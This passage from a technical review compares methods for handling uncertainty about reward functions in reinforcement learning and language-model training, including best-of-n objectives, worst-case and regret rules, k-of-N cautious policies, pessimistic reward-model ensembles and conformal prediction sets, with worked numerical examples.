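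Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then used both models in OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve earlier solutions. They chose the 50 hardest problems, which neither model had solved with 30 candidates, and report results for the 32 on which both searches completed 200 rounds. The VPO model kept solving new problems, while the GRPO model soon stopped improving. Each search tried about 600 programs per problem, which suggests that variety still helps in long searches. But the 18 missing problems could change the size of the advantage, and each training method again had only one run.

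On the UltraFeedback prompts, where VPO brought no gain, the average score of a single answer was 0.741 for GRPO and 0.700 for VPO. The untrained model also scored 0.700. For the best of 50 answers, GRPO scored 0.779 and VPO 0.776. VPO's score rose twice as much as GRPO's with the extra attempts, but only enough to make up for its lower single-answer score.

### Games and simulated tasks

Nishimori and colleagues tested RePPO, which uses the best-of-n idea to encourage exploration, on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. They trained each method with ten random seeds and plotted the combined scores. RePPO outperformed versions of PPO that had an entropy bonus, even though it had none itself. It roughly matched PQN, a strong method based on learned action values, on two of the three summary measures and beat it on the third.

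Scores in these games were highest with the parameter m between 1.2 and 1.4, where m = 1 is the ordinary objective and m = 2 is the best of two. They fell at m = 2 and m = 3, so a mild change to the learning signal worked better than the best-of-two objective. Evaluation used only the most probable action in each state, so the scores show the benefit of more varied training, not of a varied final policy.

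Craftax, a larger game of survival and exploration, gave a less favourable result. After a billion steps, the average scores over five seeds were:

| Method | Percentage of maximum reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Q-function | 9.31 | 0.93 |
| The same with an entropy bonus | 11.85 | 0.26 |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87 | 0.16 |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79 | 0.19 |

RePPO clearly beat PPO without a bonus but only matched PPO with one. It replaces the strength of the bonus with m, which also needs tuning, since raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 lost more than a percentage point. Neither experiment tests whether an explicit distribution over reward functions would improve exploration.

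Hamid and colleagues tested polychromic PPO, which rewards both success and variety, on tasks in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. They compared it with PPO and with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The table gives single-attempt success rates, in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
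| Go to an object | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pick up an object | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Sequence of instructions | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Hardest combined tasks | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Rewarding variety raised single-attempt success on every task. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the best policy under a polychromic objective can make avoidable mistakes. Ordinary training stopped well short of a perfect policy on most of these tasks, so better exploration could raise success even if the objective's best policy was imperfect. REINFORCE with an added bonus for rarely tried actions slightly overtook polychromic PPO on the instruction sequences and in the four rooms.

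Given many attempts, REINFORCE and PPO solved fewer of the 50 layouts than the policy did before training. Polychromic PPO kept solving more layouts until about 80 attempts, while the others levelled off at about 20 attempts. The agents had trained on these layouts, but polychromic PPO also did best when Hamid and colleagues moved the starting point to a different room. It then succeeded 60.6% of the time on the task of going to an object, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO.

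Polychromic PPO uses a different objective from PPO, but it also resets the simulator, which gives the agent more practice at the same decision points. Running PPO with the same resets and its ordinary objective would show how much of the gain comes from rewarding variety.

### Sets of traces in mathematical reasoning

Orney and colleagues report that Poly-EPO improved language models' pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics test sets. That was the largest gain in their tests, so the typical gain may be smaller. The models' answers were also more varied, and majority voting improved more as the number of answers grew.

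In *SPIRAL*, Hamid and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They gave their method and GRPO the same number of tokens per problem in training, which makes extra computation a less likely explanation for the results. SPIRAL matched GRPO's pass@k with as little as an eleventh of the attempts. Pass@k is measured on separate traces without combining them, so the training improved the set of traces itself.

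Hamid and colleagues then let the models combine their own answers repeatedly, starting with eight traces and grouping four at a time. SPIRAL scored up to 13.5% higher than GRPO and the untrained model, but GRPO had no training in combining answers, so this comparison partly measures practice at the task. Under majority voting, SPIRAL and GRPO performed about equally. As with Poly-EPO, the quoted figures are the largest gains, and most results appear as curves.

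### The cost to single attempts

Whether a set objective harms single attempts depends on the method. VPO clearly harmed them. In one pair of MuSiQue runs, single answers averaged 0.735 after GRPO and 0.663 after VPO, although the best of 30 answers scored 0.080 higher after VPO. If every use of the system took either one answer or the best of 30 chosen by a perfect selector, GRPO would be the better choice once single answers made up more than about 53% of uses.

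The single-answer score for VPO may overstate the loss because it averages over all three positions in a chain, including later answers that the model wrote as alternatives. A system that needs only one answer could use the first in each chain, which might be better than the average. Separate scores for each position would show whether it is.

Max@k training, with independent answers and one fixed weighting, showed no such loss in the tests by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues. Its single-attempt score was the highest of any method on ToolRL and one of the two highest on Maze, along with GRPO's. On MuSiQue, its best-of-three score was 0.757, compared with 0.711 for GRPO. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* showed that pass@k training can lower single-attempt success by giving hard prompts more weight, but these results show that the loss is not inevitable. They also provide an outside test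 of the max@k method from *The Best of N Worlds*, whereas most of the other evidence comes from the groups that proposed each method.

Models trained with SPIRAL and GRPO had about the same accuracy when they wrote a single trace, even when Hamid and colleagues allowed longer traces. In the game experiments, set objectives matched or improved single-attempt scores. This may be because these methods keep one reward function and use variety to find better actions. VPO instead trains a model to produce answers that do well under many different weightings, so some answers earn less reward under the weighting used in the evaluation.

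These results may not carry over to larger models. The language models trained with ROSA, VPO and SPIRAL had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used several sizes, but they changed the task along with the size, so their results don't show how size affects the gain. A larger model might more reliably give three different answers when asked, which would help VPO. It might also solve so many problems at the first attempt that further attempts add little. Training several sizes of one model on the same task, with several seeds for each, would show which effect is stronger.

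## When only one action will be carried out

Often nobody can compare several actions before one takes effect. A car either brakes or doesn't, and an assistant can't replace an email it has already sent with a better draft. If the aim is to maximize expected reward, the earlier result applies, so uncertainty about the reward gives no reason to mix actions. Caution or mixing can be right only under a different aim, such as doing well in the worst case.

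### Worst case and regret

We can add to the running example an action C that has a reward of 0.6 whichever reward function is right. An action's regret under a reward function is the gap between the action's reward and the best available reward.

| Action | Reward if A is right | Reward if B is right | Expected reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
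| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A has the highest expected reward. C is best under the worst-case rule because it has the highest value in the "lowest reward" column, and under minimax regret because it has the smallest value in the last column. A perfect selector who sees two actions would do best with {A, B}, which scores 1.

Neither cautious rule uses the probabilities. If A were right 99% of the time, both would still favour C and give up 0.39 of expected reward. They make most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, or when a bad outcome would be intolerable.

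The two rules can also disagree. Suppose a third reward function pays 0 for every action. The lowest reward is then 0 for all three actions, so the worst-case rule can't separate them, but the largest regrets don't change and C's is still the smallest. Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an action nobody would take can change the choice. Go back to two reward functions and add an action D that pays −2 if A is right and 2 if B is right. D has the largest regret, 3, but it raises the best available reward to 2 when B is right. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 2, 1 and 1.4, so the choice moves from C to B.

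### Tossing a coin against the worst case

If C gives a reward of only 0.4, it still has the best worst case of any single action. But a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever reward function is right, so its worst case is better than that of all three actions. Mixing improves the worst case here whenever C's reward is less than 0.5. However, if A is right 75% of the time, always taking A gives an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss.

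The guarantee depends on the order of events. The coin maximises the lowest expected reward,

min over R of E[R(Y)],

where Y is the action that the policy draws. This assumes that whatever determines the reward function can't react to the toss. A user who meant one thing by a query before the system answered satisfies the assumption. An opponent who sees the action first does not. The score against such an opponent is

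E[min over R of R(Y)],

which is a weighted average of 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so the best policy always takes C. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) draws the same distinction for randomised solutions to optimisation problems: if the algorithm outputs one solution at random, the worst case should adapt to that solution.

A second objection applies even if nothing reacts. Once the coin has landed on A, the reward will be 1 or 0, so the worst case is 0. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would then rather take C, which gives 0.4 for certain, and so would want to ignore the toss.

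Economists have debated this since 1961, when Howard Raiffa criticised ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown probabilities. In Baillon, Halevy and Li's summary, he argued that people can turn unknown probabilities into known ones by letting a random device choose for them. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing matters, because a coin toss before the uncertainty resolves evens out the expected rewards but not the final ones.

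Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, consider two bets, one on whether Athens is at least 20°C and one on whether Beijing is. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between them still ends up with an uncertain bet, and now has to think about two unfamiliar climates instead of one. The paper therefore models a person who dislikes the toss. In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (2014), Saito treats the effect of randomising as a matter of belief, and derives from a person's choices how far that person thinks it removes the uncertainty.

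The guarantee is most concrete when one unknown reward function governs many decisions. Over 1,000 requests, a separate coin toss for each request gives about 500 successes whichever function is right, while always taking A gives either 1,000 or none. Alternating between A and B also gives 500, so randomness has an advantage over alternating only if an opponent could predict the pattern, or if a person facing a single decision values the expected reward before the toss.

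### Policies that become cautious in unfamiliar situations

The k-of-N rules are a family of objectives that lie between expected reward and the worst case. The designer draws N reward functions from the reward distribution and scores the policy by its average under the k least favourable ones. If k equals N, the score is the expected reward. If k is 1 and N is large, the score approaches the worst case. If k and N grow in proportion, it approaches the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst k/N share of cases.

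In the running example with k = 1, always taking A scores 1 only if all N draws reward A, which has probability 0.75ᴺ, or 0.56 for N = 2 and 0.42 for N = 3. If C's reward is 0.6, the best policy switches from A to C at N = 2. If C's reward is 0.4, the best policy is still A at N = 2 but switches to the even coin at N = 3. Mixing can be optimal because the rule picks the unfavourable functions for the policy as a whole, before the policy draws an action.

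Chen and Bowling introduced the family in 2012. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), its main attraction is that the sampling procedure amounts to a two-player game, which a known algorithm can solve efficiently. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, combined it with an ensemble of neural networks that had each learned the reward function from the same data. Their method repeats four steps:

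1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Find the k models under which the current policy does worst, and average them.
3. Under that average, calculate how much better each action would do than the policy.
4. Add these advantages to a running total, and take each action next time in proportion to its positive total.

The first test used images of handwritten digits. Ten actions each named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. An eleventh, "ask for help", always gave 0.25, but the method did not mark it as safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on digits alone, then showed them pictures of clothing and letters, with no rewards and no further learning.

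When the method chose the unfavourable models separately for each image, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of let

images. A policy that maximised a single network's predicted reward asked for help on less than 2% of clothing images. On the familiar digits, the 1-of-20 policy also asked less than 2% of the time, and every policy was at least 96.9% accurate, so its caution with unfamiliar images did little harm there.

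The effect was much weaker when the unfavourable models had to be the same for all the images. The 1-of-20 policy then asked for help on 29% of the clothing images, and no policy asked for help on more than about 6% of the letter images. This is probably because a network that gives an action a low reward on one image may give it a high reward on another, so averages over thousands of images differ little between networks. A designer who cares about each decision separately should choose the unfavourable reward functions separately for each decision.

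In harder versions, the cautious action was less obvious. One version had no help action, and naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong. The reward for naming zero was 1 if correct and −0.22 if wrong, and for nine it was 10 if correct and −1.22 if wrong. When shown clothing, the more cautious policies chose lower digits. Another version offered help only when a signal was on, and the cautious policies never asked for it when the signal was off.

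The last test was a simulated car that earned reward for distance and incurred a penalty proportional to its speed when it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues put them on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks in the ensemble had extended the roadside penalty to the road, and the k-of-N rule gave weight to those networks.

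The policies have to learn this caution from the training data. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits, lowering k relative to N did not make them more cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a constant reward. With 10% of the digits, lowering k did increase caution, and by more than it had with the full dataset. When the reward for asking for help was 0.5 instead of 0.25, the cautious policies asked for help on nearly all the unfamiliar images.

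The method also needs networks that disagree about unfamiliar cases. If all of them had ignored obstacles on the road, even 1-of-20 would have driven at full speed. The method is still far from practical for large systems because it keeps a separate entry for every state, must evaluate each policy exactly, and assumes that the effects of actions are certain.

### Pessimistic ensembles of reward models

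Developers of language models have mostly used a simpler form of pessimism. They score each answer with several reward models and train on one cautious summary of the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such summaries: the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Later work often subtracts the standard deviation instead.

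Whether we subtract the variance or the standard deviation matters when the scale of the rewards changes. A has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875, and C is worth 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, subtracting λ times the variance leaves A worth 0.66, which is more than C. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, the variance grows a hundredfold, so A is worth −1.9 and C is worth 6. The standard deviation grows only tenfold, so subtracting it gives the same choice at any scale. Here that choice is C, since A is worth 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32.

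All these summaries apply pessimism to each answer separately, as if an opponent could choose the reward function after seeing which answer was drawn. Each summary reduces the ensemble to a single reward function, which a policy can always maximise without randomising. With C at 0.4, the minimum is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so the policy always chooses C.

Coste and colleagues wanted to prevent overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for five smaller ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the mean score led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three methods beat the average single model, by up to about 75%. In reinforcement learning,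 the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

Later results are less favourable to the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences between these statistics were small, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. The choice of ensemble members mattered more. In a summarisation task, when a single reward model picked the best of many summaries, its pick beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their first stage of training, as in the study by Coste and colleagues, and to 90% with one whose members had separate first stages.

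The shared errors discussed earlier remain whichever summary the designer uses. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but roughly half of the model's answers were lists after training with an ensemble, because all the ensemble's members overrated them.

In a small test by Afrin and Shihab, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer to 13 problems, as did choosing with an uncertainty penalty. Using the mean score gave 12, and using the best single judge gave 9. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether the minimum is better than the mean. GX-Chen and colleagues reported that their best-of-n method beat pessimistic ensembles, but as explained earlier, pessimism had little chance of doing well in their test.

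Researchers still disagree about whether to use the minimum or the average. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum because it is simple and, in that paper's view, handles uncertainty better. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses a minimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging and proves that the gains from training carry over to the true reward if the averaged reward is close enough to it.

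Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these summaries are versions of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards r of an answer. A very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the first two terms of the expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With C at 0.6, A is worth 0.64 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 0.5, so the choice moves from A to C. Seen this way, the designer is choosing a degree of pessimism, and the minimum is the extreme setting.

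### Ignoring the least likely cases

Another way to make a worst-case objective less pessimistic is to leave out possibilities that are unlikely enough. A prediction set is a set of possible states of the world, here candidate reward functions, that contains the true one with at least a stated probability. The system then takes the action whose worst outcome across that set is best.

If the set has to be right 75% of the time, it can consist of just the function that rewards A. The system then takes A, which guarantees a reward of 1 if the set is right. If the set has to be right 90% of the time, it must contain both functions, and the system takes C, which guarantees a reward of 0.6.

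Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this procedure, with a well-chosen set, is optimal for maximising the value at risk, the reward that an action reaches or exceeds with the stated probability. Conformal prediction can build valid sets from data without a correct model of the world. However, the stated probability then holds on average over all situations, so the sets may fail more often in some kinds of situation than in others.

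Value at risk also does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. An action that gives a reward of 1 in 95% of cases and −1,000 in the rest has a value at risk of 1 at the 90% level. Its average reward over the worst 10% of cases, which a k-of-N rule approximates, is about −500. If rare failures could be disastrous, the k-of-N score is the safer choice.

### When every attempt has consequences

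A designer can combine the best-of-n objective, which is optimistic about actions because it counts only the best one in the set, with the cautious rules above, which are pessimistic about reward functions. With a perfect selector, the pair {A, B} scores 1 under both reward functions, so its worst case is better than C's 0.6. Even an extremely cautious designer should therefore offer the pair, provided that the rejected action has no effect.

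That condition is essential. Suppose that an action D gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and −10 otherwise, while doing nothing gives 0. D's expected reward is −7.8, but adding D to a set that contains "do nothing" raises the expected best reward from 0 to 0.2, because the best reward is still 0 when D gives −10.

A policy trained on independent draws would learn to take D. If it does so with probability d, the best-of-n objective is

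0.2(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) − 8dⁿ,

because the set scores −10 only if every draw is D and D turns out badly. Setting the slope to zero gives d = 1/(1 + 40^(1/(n−1))).

| Draws | Best probability of D | Best-of-n score | Average total reward if every draw takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.005 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.11 | −7.1 |
| 8 | 37% | 0.19 | −23.2 |

Larger sets make this worse, because they almost certainly contain a harmless action that hides the damage. As n grows, the training score rises while the real result declines.

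Keeping the draws in a test environment avoids this only if the selector is very reliable. Suppose the selector always picks D when D is good, but also picks D in a fraction e of the cases where D is bad. The pair of D and "do nothing" is then worth 0.2 − 8e, which is negative when e exceeds 2.5%.

If all the actions will take effect and their rewards add up, the right score for a set is the sum of its rewards. The expected sum is n times the expected reward of one draw, so the best policy always does nothing. If testing an action causes a smaller harm h, the designer can subtract h for each attempt, whether or not the selector picks that action. Trying D once alongside "do nothing" is then worthwhile only if h is below 0.2.
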